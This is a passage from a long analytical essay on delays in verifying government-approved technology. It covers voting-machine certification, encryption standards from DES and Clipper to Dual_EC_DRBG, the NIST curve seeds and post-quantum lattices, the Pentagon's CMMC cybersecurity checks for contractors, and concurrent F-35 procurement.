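Florida shows that a state could change course quickly if it had the money. In 2007 its legislature voted to replace most DREs with scanners, and counties did so in time for the 2008 presidential election. Elsewhere, the federal grants had been a one-time payment, and local governments usually have to pay at least part of the cost of new equipment. In a GAO survey published in 2018, only 11 states said they covered the whole cost.

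After the first wave of purchases, officials generally put off buying again until 2014 to 2016, according to the EAC report submitted by Hovland. Many paperless DREs stayed in use until 2018 to 2020, when Congress provided another $1.2 billion for elections. Since 2003 the average machine has stayed in service for 9.7 years, so a bad machine bought in 2005 could easily have remained in use until 2015.

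Money is only part of the explanation. A new system requires retraining poll workers, and officials often prefer the maker they know, which may also accept the old machines as a trade-in. Louisiana chose a new supplier in 2018, but the governor cancelled the contract because of errors in the bidding process. A 2021 law then required systems to be assessed against certification standards before bidding, and the state was still testing candidates when the EAC report came out in 2026. Requiring testing before purchase has left Louisiana using its old machines for several more years, though its secretary of state says parts for them are impossible to find.

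### The position in 2026

The 2005 guidelines stayed in use for years. The EAC adopted an update in 2015, but no maker submitted a system for testing against it. A much stricter version, VVSG 2.0, followed in February 2021. The first laboratory was accredited to test against it in December 2022, and the first system, Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, passed in July 2025. By October 2026 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems that had passed, two of them versions of the Hart product. Another is from the non-profit VotingWorks (2026), whose source code is public.

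Certification now also gives election officials a way to check that the machines they receive run the software that was tested, a match that reviewers of Huawei's code were unable to confirm for years. Once a system passes, its maker supplies a copy of the software compiled under controlled conditions, and the EAC keeps it with a digital fingerprint. Officials can compare that fingerprint with the one from the software on their machines.

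The gap between standard and product was longer this time, more than four years compared with just over three for the 2005 guidelines. It did less harm because states could keep buying systems certified to the older version. A few states require newly approved systems to meet the latest guidelines, so purchases there have to wait for testing. Some other states' laws still name an older standard, which could keep the newer systems out.

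Few voters will use the new systems soon. The EAC report estimates that replacing all the country's voting equipment with these systems in 2028 would cost $2.71 billion. It also estimates that, at past replacement rates, officials will have replaced only about 16 per cent of today's equipment by that year's presidential election. The DREs still in use will then be 18 years old on average.

The EAC lost all four of its commissioners in 2026. One resigned in April, and on 9 July the White House removed two others and allowed the last to resign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). The EAC had also lacked a quorum from December 2010 to January 2015 and from March 2018 to February 2019, which delayed new guidelines and the accreditation of laboratories.

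EAC staff can still certify systems under existing policies, and they approved the VotingWorks system in September (Stella 2026, *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). But they cannot adopt new guidelines. A draft of the next version, VVSG 2.1, was with the EAC's advisory committees in May, and it cannot take effect until at least three commissioners are in office to vote for it.

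## Encryption: standards adopted on the word of a better-informed agency

A federal agency that wanted to check an encryption method in the early 1970s had almost nobody to hire, whereas an election official who doubted a voting machine in 2003 could in principle have hired a university team to take it apart. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, held most of the knowledge of cryptography in the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The National Science Foundation still regarded the NSA in 1978 as the only part of the government with competent cryptologists, according to staff findings in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978).

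A 1965 statute gave the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) the power to write standards for the government's purchase and use of computers. NBS could make an encryption method compulsory for federal agencies, but it needed the NSA to judge whether the method was any good. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, NBS had the formal authority and the NSA had much of the real authority.

Buyers could not learn much from experience, because an encrypted message looks the same whether or not a third party can read it. The NSA wanted American communications to be secure and everyone else's to be readable, and a buyer could not tell which of these conflicting aims was behind a particular piece of advice.

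### DES: a short key and secret reasons

NBS asked the public for encryption algorithms in May 1973 and received few responses. After a second request in August 1974, IBM submitted an algorithm that had grown out of work for a bank's cash machines. The NSA advised IBM on the design and evaluated the result for NBS, which issued it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. Federal agencies had to use DES to protect unclassified data. Private companies adopted it too. *The Data Encryption Standard*, an account by Smid and Branstad of NBS, attributes this partly to the government's endorsement, which implied an approved degree of security.

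A DES key, the secret number that controls the scrambling, has 56 binary digits (bits). That allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and anyone could work out roughly how long it would take to try them all. In October 1975 the cryptographer Martin Hellman warned NBS that an intelligence agency could build a computer with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, for about $20 million. It would try every key in 20 hours.

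NBS held two workshops to hear the critics. At the one on key length, most participants thought that a machine to try every key would take two to ten years to build and then at least six months to finish the search. Likely users and vendors agreed that a longer key would have cost little more, but they considered 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years. Some also feared that a change would make the products impossible to export.

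The Senate committee's staff found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key was sufficient. By one account, the NSA had wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for about $130,000 that could find a DES key in 4.5 days on average, according to the history *Data Encryption Standard*. At that speed, finding a 48-bit key would have taken about 25 minutes, and finding a 64-bit key more than three years.

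The forecast of 10 to 15 years was therefore quite good, but the government was still using DES after 21 years. A former NSA evaluator named George recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the teams had not expected DES to last so long and had not planned for a longer key.

The critics could not do similar arithmetic on the S-boxes, eight fixed tables at the heart of DES. The algorithm mixes each 64-bit block with the key in 16 rounds, and in every round each table turns six bits into four. DES would be trivial to break without the tables because they are its only nonlinear part. NBS published the tables but not all the reasons for them. IBM said the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information and the agency had asked the company to keep quiet. Critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the designers could use. The mathematicians at the second workshop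 did not find one, but some objected that they could not fully assess the algorithm without the design criteria.

Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine combines both messages with the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference between them, and the attacker can try to follow that difference through the rounds. The attacker can predict only with some probability how the tables will change the difference. For one input difference, for example, 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs to the first table give the same output difference, so an attacker who predicts that output difference is right a quarter of the time.

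Coppersmith, who had helped design the DES tables to resist this attack, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known about it by 1974. One design rule limited the attacker's chance of predicting the difference at each table to at most one in four. Other rules forced the difference through at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about 19 tables over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to follow. If the tables behave independently, the chance of predicting the whole path is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion. Biham and Shamir estimated that their best attack on DES needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine.

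IBM kept the criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack to other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but readers do not have to trust him, since they can test the published tables against the rules he lists. Other researchers had already worked out several of the rules from the tables. Resistance to this one attack gives an innocent explanation for the choices that had looked most suspicious, though it does not rule out every trap door.

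The verification lag on the DES tables was about 13 years for the agencies and banks that relied on the standard. It was arguably zero for the government as a whole, because the NSA's specialists, who were not the ones who had to buy the product, had tested the algorithm before NBS adopted it.

Waiting for an outside check of DES would have been hard to justify. Ordinary users' alternatives were outdated wartime methods and proprietary ones that only their vendors understood. Few outsiders could have checked DES in 1977, and it gave the new public field of cryptography something to study.

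### Clipper: a right of access with a flaw in it

In 1984 the NSA began a programme to replace DES with unpublished algorithms that it alone would design. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack.

Clipper's key escrow also gave the government a control right over users. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the device began each transmission by sending a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted with another key known to the government. Investigators with a court order could use that copy to decrypt the call.

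The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly NBS, invited 11 outside experts to examine Skipjack. They had to obtain security clearances and agree to report their conclusions without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted included Walter Tuchman, who had led the IBM team that developed DES.

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) noted in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that the security of a call depended on the whole system, and they extended their review to other components. But the report, finished about three months after the government announced Clipper, dealt mainly with the cipher. They found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut.

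The flaw that embarrassed the government was in the escrow mechanism. In May 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, circulated a draft paper showing that a user could keep the cipher's protection while defeating the government's access. NIST (1994) replied that the basic design objective "was met" and that the technology was voluntary for the private sector. Dorothy Denning, one of the five reviewers, did not think the flaw undermined Clipper.

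NIST had a point for people who wanted privacy, because the flaw did not expose their calls. But the flaw let users get around the government's right of access, which was what made Clipper different from other encryption chips. The government had approved the design as a federal standard in February 1994 without discovering it.

Blaze's draft came only about three months after the standard. He could work with the hardware and, unlike the official reviewers, was free to publish the details of what he found. Very few people bought Clipper devices, so the mistake did little harm.

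### Dual_EC_DRBG and the limits of a FIPS 140 certificate

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so most security products contain a random number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four of them. The NSA had developed one, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was slow and had visible faults even as a source of random numbers. According to cryptographer Matthew Green's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), NIST and the NSA released it with very little explanation.

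The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to work out the number afterwards. It keeps a secret number *s* and uses two published points, *P* and *Q*. In slightly simplified form, each step does two things:

- It outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*.
- It takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number.

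Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can recover *sQ* from an output and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, this reveals the next secret number, from which they can compute every later output. The smallest version of the generator omits 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could show that such a *d* exists, but not that anyone knew it. Whoever chose the points could have started with *Q* and *d* and multiplied them to get *P*, while an outsider would have to solve the infeasible problem to find *d*. When *Wired* covered the story, NIST answered that there was no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. That was true, but examining the standard could not have produced such evidence.

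Meanwhile, products with Dual_EC_DRBG passed the government's tests. FIPS 140 is the federal standard for cryptographic modules, the chips and software libraries that encrypt a product's data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified data must use modules validated against it. The maker hires an accredited laboratory, which tests whether the module carries out approved algorithms correctly, protects its keys and checks itself for faults. NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

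The algorithm tests grew out of a programme for DES, under which NBS had validated 31 products by 1988. According to Smid and Branstad, NBS designed the DES tests so that a device that passed them all very likely implemented the standard correctly. By then NBS also had an automated test, which makers could take by telephone, for a related standard on message authentication.

A conformance test of this kind gives the product an input and compares its output with the answer the standard prescribes. For Dual_EC_DRBG, that answer was calculated from the published points *P* and *Q*, so a product that followed the standard exactly passed even though it contained the trap door. If a maker had substituted safer points, its product would have given different answers and failed. Nobody in the validation process was assigned to ask where the published points came from.

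Validation could also miss simpler problems. In December 2013, the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed that a bug in its validated module stopped Dual_EC_DRBG from working at all. Apparently nobody had tried to use the generator.

Other products did use it. In 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents, the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. It also emerged that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in its software. NIST withdrew the algorithm in 2014. Even so, Green cautions in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that absolute proof of a backdoor is almost never available, so researchers have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences.

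A verification lag explains only part of the Dual_EC_DRBG case. Outsiders needed about a year to establish that the design allowed a trap door. NIST then left the algorithm in the standard for another seven years, although the remedy was easy because the same document offered three alternatives. To remove it sooner, NIST would have had to treat an unexplained constant from an interested party as a sufficient reason to act, since better testing would not have shortened this second delay.

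### The elliptic-curve seeds

The affair cast doubt on an older and much more widely used standard. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message or runs a website. The NSA supplied a number called a seed for each curve "with no explanation or justification", according to *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company whose model eventually worked out where the curves came from. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers it reasonable to have suspected the curves, given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG.

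The standard put each seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, and used the result to set part of the curve's equation. This stopped anyone from choosing a curve first and working back to a seed, but the NSA could still have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. People searched for the phrase for years. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for finding it, which would triple if the winner donated the money to charity.

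In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of the company's Claude model how the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves were generated, without mentioning the joke, and had the answer in under half an hour (Faridi, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, 2026). The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator on Unix computers, started from the clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most heavily used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started at 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997. Valsorda confirmed the result by repeating the procedure with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

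The discovery limits how many curves the NSA could have tried. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves by exploiting 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed, or about 10²¹ possibilities. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the Bernstein and Lange technique and leaves too little room for any deliberate backdoor. The estimate allows for 16 seeds because the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others.

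The answer came 26 years after the standard. In that time, the curves came to protect much of the web and joined the NSA's own list of algorithms for national security systems, as Valsorda noted when he announced the bounty. Most specialists had trusted them anyway. In 2015, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that every other cryptographer had missed for 15 years. The long silence still did harm by leaving room for doubt. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubt "chips away at trust" in the internet's infrastructure.

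### What buyers could tell at the time

Trust in the NSA proved justified for the DES tables and the curve seeds, but not for Dual_EC_DRBG. The three looked much alike to a buyer at adoption because each contained numbers that the NSA had supplied or helped to shape, and the government vouched for each without a full explanation. A buyer who avoided Dual_EC_DRBG by never trusting the NSA would also have rejected two sound designs.

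The NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money, which was possible evidence that the tables were sound, since the advice would have been reckless if they had a weakness that others might find. Such a recommendation would not rule out a trap door like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, because only the holder of *d* can use it. The NSA could have recommended such a generator to its own side at little risk, provided that it kept *d* secret.

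Buyers could tell more by the end of 2007. Critics of DES and of the curves had only a suspicion, while Shumow and Ferguson had a worked-out method that lacked just one number. A careful buyer could then have avoided Dual_EC_DRBG without knowing whether the NSA was guilty. But few federal purchasers were likely to follow the cryptographic literature, and the certificates they checked had not changed.

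These cases are also weak evidence of how often such trust is safe, because they are all famous. Two of them became famous because the design looked suspicious, so a list like this would leave out any unexplained number that nobody questioned.

### Rechecking a standard in 2026

NIST now develops its main encryption standards in public, as it has since the open competition for AES, the successor to DES. Its newest standards are for post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand future quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, hide secrets in lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with a regular algebraic structure to save time and space.

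On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results, found with an unreleased model, that included a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. Two weeks earlier it had shown the work to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG issued its assessment on the day of publication.

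CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is important in theory but harmless for now. The size of a structured lattice depends on the degree *n* of each component and the number of components *k*. With *k* fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by raising *k*, which makes the attack harder. Against even their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations, but even they are far from practical.

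The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken algorithm. It also urged NIST to standardise more methods that rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

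The whole exchange took 17 days from the first private disclosure, whereas critics of DES waited well over a decade for its design criteria. In 2026 the standards were public, the finding came from outside the government, and the panel published its reasoning for others to check. *The Record* reported that the proofs are machine-checked, so their correctness does not depend on Anthropic's word.

Anthropic's negative findings are harder to verify. The company reported no improvement in attacks using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. A failed search is informative only if readers know how thorough it was, so CIRG asked AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

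A few organisations again hold some of the most important knowledge. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected systems. The NSA has advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and most organisations will have to decide how urgently to act without seeing the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are at least following the advice themselves and have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

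## Defence contractors' security: rules enforced by self-assessment

Much of what the Pentagon requires of its contractors' computer networks is easy to check, unlike a cipher in the 1970s, which very few people could judge. An auditor can quickly see whether a firm requires more than a password to log in, or locks accounts after repeated failed attempts. The Pentagon made measures like these compulsory in 2016 and then mostly took its contractors' word that they had adopted them. The main obstacle to checking was the number of firms, because the Pentagon relies on about 200,000 and somebody has to pay for each check.

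### A clause that asked for no proof

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) contains the Pentagon's additions to the federal purchasing rules. Its clause 252.204-7012 applies to firms that hold controlled unclassified information. This is sensitive government information, such as technical data about weapons, that is not classified but may not be made public. The clause requires these firms to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Firms had until the end of 2017 to meet all 110. A firm promised to comply when it signed a contract, and the Pentagon did not routinely ask for evidence.

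In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Inspector General to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information as promised. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. The auditors dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the firm held no such information, or it kept the information on government networks. They added a tenth firm to the remaining nine to follow up on weaknesses they had reported in 2018.

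The deficiencies at the nine firms included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication, known but unfixed vulnerabilities, and unprotected information on removable media such as USB sticks. In a separate case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the Pentagon agency in charge acted promptly to remove it.

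The sample was non-statistical, so the auditors could not use it to estimate how many of the 12,075 firms fell short. The result is still hard to explain by bad luck. If half of all contractors had been free of such deficiencies, the probability that nine chosen at random would all have them would be 1 in 512.

The Inspector General found that the contracting offices had no process for verifying a firm's security before or after awarding a contract. Some did not know which of their contracts involved controlled information, and the offices did not always mark the documents or tell the firm what category of information it was handling. The Inspector General concluded that the department did not know how much of its information contractors held and could not determine whether they were protecting it.

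In February 2022 the Inspector General published a second audit, of ten universities and companies that did military research. They too had failed to apply some of the required controls, again because contracting officers had not verified compliance.

Since November 2020, the Pentagon has required firms under the clause to score themselves and post the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A firm starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most of the requirements it has not met, depending on how important each one is, so the lowest possible score is −203. Contracting officers can now see a firm's score, but in most cases the firm calculated it itself.

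### The certification programme

The larger remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon announced in early 2020 after Congress had told it to develop a consistent framework for contractors' security. CMMC adds few new security requirements. Its main purpose is to check whether firms meet the ones they already have, and it makes the check a condition of winning a contract, which is a pre-adoption gate. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

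| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses the firm | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The firm itself | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or, if the information is defence-related, a private assessor | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessment centre | Every three years |

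At every level, the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Contractors hire and pay the private companies that assess them, just as voting machine makers hire their testing laboratories. As safeguards, an accreditation body called The Cyber AB authorises the assessment companies, under a contract that costs the Pentagon nothing, and the Pentagon's own assessors first check each assessment company's own networks against the same 110 requirements.

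Industry objected that the first version of CMMC was too complex and too expensive, especially for small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version. It estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

Rule-making took another four years. According to the Federal Register (2025), the department proposed the programme's rule in December 2023 and made it final in October 2024. A second rule, published in September 2025, wrote CMMC into contracts. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and mostly required self-assessments. The second phase was to make assessments by private assessors a general condition for Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026. Level 3 and then full coverage were to follow by late 2028.

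### Too few assessors

When the Pentagon wrote the programme's rule, it estimated that about 76,600 firms would need a certificate from a private assessor. PreVeil, which sells security software to small contractors, gives a similar figure of about 80,000 in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*. GAO reported that in December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment companies and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead an assessment.

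Checking 76,600 firms every three years means about 25,500 assessments a year. If each assessment had one of the 290 lead assessors in charge, every lead assessor would have to finish one about every three working days. Demand would have started lower, because the requirement applied only as new contracts came up. More assessors were in training, and another 28 companies were going through the approval process. Even so, the number of assessors would have had to grow several times over.

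GAO found that the Pentagon had not assessed this risk or planned for it. Officials told GAO that private capacity was outside the department's control, and that they had not known they needed to document such factors. If a shortage arose, they expected to waive the assessments. GAO pointed out that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if frequent, could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying compliance. Pentagon policy also ruled out waivers for some contracts open only to firms cleared for secret work. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems.

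The Pentagon's staff were not ready either. The programme office wanted 70 per cent of the relevant purchasing workforce to take each new course within a year, or about 113,000 people for the introductory course. By September 2025, seven months after that course opened, 267 had finished it.

The shortage of assessors was partly predictable. Assessors need customers, and the Pentagon had already redesigned the programme once and spent years on the rules. An assessment company that invested in early 2020 would have waited more than five years for the first phase, which still did not generally require its services.

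### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, four months after GAO's warning, the Pentagon suspended the second phase. According to an official news story, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. But she gave more weight to the cost of compliance for small firms. In her memorandum, quoted in Law360's *DOD’s Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, she called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base rapidly.

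The Pentagon kept its control right and gave up most of the planned checking. Contractors still have to meet all 110 requirements, report incidents, post their scores and affirm their compliance every year, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a law firm's alert (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Contracting officers were to remove the suspended assessments from open tenders as soon as possible, and from existing contracts by the next option period or routine amendment. Until then, a firm whose contract requires an outside assessment still has to get one.

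It is not quite clear whether an official can still ask for a private assessment in a new contract. Fuentes and colleagues thought an official could, because the rules for the first phase allow it at the department's discretion. But according to the DoD CIO website, the programme "may only require self-assessments" during the pause, alongside selected assessments by government staff.

A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. The Pentagon also asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, which ran to over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This support is weak evidence for the merits of either, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

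Contractors also complained that the government marks controlled information inconsistently, a problem the Inspector General had criticised seven years earlier. Better marking might cut costs without weakening any check, because a firm that knows which files are sensitive can protect a small part of its network instead of all of it.

By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). By early December the planned start date for the private assessments had passed, and the department had apparently not announced a replacement for them.

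On 23 June 2026 the council in charge of the federal purchasing rules updated a proposal to protect controlled information under all federal contracts, with requirements derived from the same NIST publication. If the proposal becomes final in that form, many more firms will have to provide these protections, while the department with the most experience of the subject has paused its plan to check them.

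The verification lag, counted from the deadline for meeting the requirements, was about a year and a half for the nine firms in the 2019 audit. For most of the other firms, it is almost nine years so far.

### What small firms pay, and for what

*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies the effect on small businesses as the main reason for the pause. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) said that the programme's pressures had caused many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving, and put the cost for a single firm at close to $600,000. The SBA's independent Office of Advocacy had earlier argued that the Pentagon underestimated the cost of compliance, according to its *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program Small Business Impacts* (2026).

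Losing suppliers also harms security if it leaves the Pentagon with only one source for a part, or none. Lampert and Stone reported that extra costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars were deterring some small aerospace suppliers. An industry association told them that some firms were reconsidering the defence market, but it blamed an accumulation of regulations, so it is hard to say how many would stay if only this one were removed.

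Putting the required protections in place costs more than having them assessed. Fuentes and colleagues cite estimates of about $105,000 for a private assessment and, for a small business, $148,200 in the first year for the protections. For a larger firm the protections cost $543,400. The suspension therefore spares a small firm about two-fifths of the combined bill. The rest pays for protections it has been required to have since it first signed a contract with the clause. PreVeil puts the price of an assessment much lower, at $30,000 to $50,000, which would make the saving smaller.

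This weakens the argument from cost. A firm that already met the 110 requirements would pay only for the assessment, spread over three years. A firm that would need several hundred thousand dollars of security work to pass an outside check has probably not been doing what its contract requires. Some of the requirements may be excessive for a small machine shop, and the Pentagon did ask industry which ones add little security for their cost. But the remedy for that would be to shorten the list. The suspension instead left all 110 requirements in force and removed the means of finding out which firms follow them.

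Davies objected instead that an assessment shows compliance on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also noted that CMMC does not address the machinery on a factory floor. Both criticisms are reasonable. The programme also still uses the 2020 revision of the NIST publication, which NIST replaced in May 2024. However, a self-assessment every three years also shows compliance on only one day, and does so less reliably. Continuous monitoring could do better than either kind of assessment, but the Pentagon would first have to build it.

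In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer who had led the programme's early development, argued against loosening the standard. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, had called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" for making sure contractors carry out the clause. The Cyber AB defended the private assessments as the opposite of bureaucracy and offered to help reduce duplicate paperwork, though its role depends on the programme.

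Some evidence supports them. Besides the Inspector General's audits, Fuentes and colleagues mention industry reports that private assessors had found export-control violations unknown to the firms. A self-assessment could hardly have found these, since the firms did not know what to look for.

### Lawsuits in place of inspection

With outside assessments on hold, the government relies mainly on the threat of action under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. A senior official at each contractor signs the yearly affirmation of compliance. If it is false, the government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. The government does not have to prove a deliberate lie, because the law also covers "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's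 behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

The Justice Department has pursued such cases under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative since 2021. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had posted a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. Later in 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 to settle allegations that a university laboratory had lacked required protections and that the score it relied on was false. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had brought that case.

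These suits cost much less than assessing everyone, and they can be brought against a firm that passes an inspection and then lets its security lapse. They might also deter dishonesty. By the earlier arithmetic of detection and penalty, a larger firm that could save $543,400 by skipping the protections would find honesty cheaper only if it saw more than about a 12 per cent chance of paying $4.6 million. Settlements have been rare relative to the tens of thousands of contractors, so the real chance of paying is probably much lower, although executives may also fear for their reputations and future contracts.

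A more basic problem is that the Act can expose weak security only if somebody already knows about it. MORSECORP learned its true score from an outside consultant. Georgia Tech had specialised security staff who could recognise a violation, but a machine shop with 20 employees may have nobody who can. Such a firm may also sincerely believe its own score, and an honest mistake does not break the law. The government's failure to mark its information properly would support a firm's claim that it had not known the rules applied.

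A settlement compensates the Treasury, but it comes long after any theft of designs. The Pentagon also does not learn from it which other suppliers have the same weakness.

The suspension may increase contractors' legal risk. A certificate from a private assessor would have given executives some independent support for the yearly affirmation they sign, which now usually rests on the firm's own assessment. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* makes a similar point, as do Fuentes and colleagues, who suggest that firms consider completing assessments already under way. Law firms stand to gain from such warnings, but the advice is sound for companies that can afford it. The small firms that the suspension was meant to help are the least likely to pay for an optional assessment, so the Pentagon will probably learn least about their security.

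## Weapons software: accepted and paid for before testing is finished

The Pentagon had too few assessors to check its contractors' networks, but it has far more capacity to check weapons. It has test ranges, military test squadrons and, since 1983, an independent office that reports the results to Congress. Even so, it bought F-35 fighters for about 17 years before it finished testing how well they would perform in combat. It has since accepted upgraded F-35s knowing they were not ready to fight.

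### Why programmes buy before they finish testing

Concurrency means producing a system while engineers are still developing and testing it. Its main purpose is to save time. A fighter can take well over a decade to develop, while the aircraft it will replace grow old. A factory that waits for the last test may also lose its skilled workers and suppliers.

Steady orders also encourage contractors to invest. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, agreed on at least 850 more aircraft for US forces over ten years. In return, Lockheed will spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme, according to Seapower's *Department of War and Lockheed Martin Finalize Landmark 10-Year F-35 Deal* (2026). Congress still has to authorise and fund the purchases.

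Another motive for starting production early is political. A programme is much harder to cancel once squadrons fly the aircraft and factories depend on the orders. Seven other countries help develop and produce the F-35, and twelve more are buying it. Supporters of a programme rarely state this motive, and it is hard to tell how often it decides when production starts.

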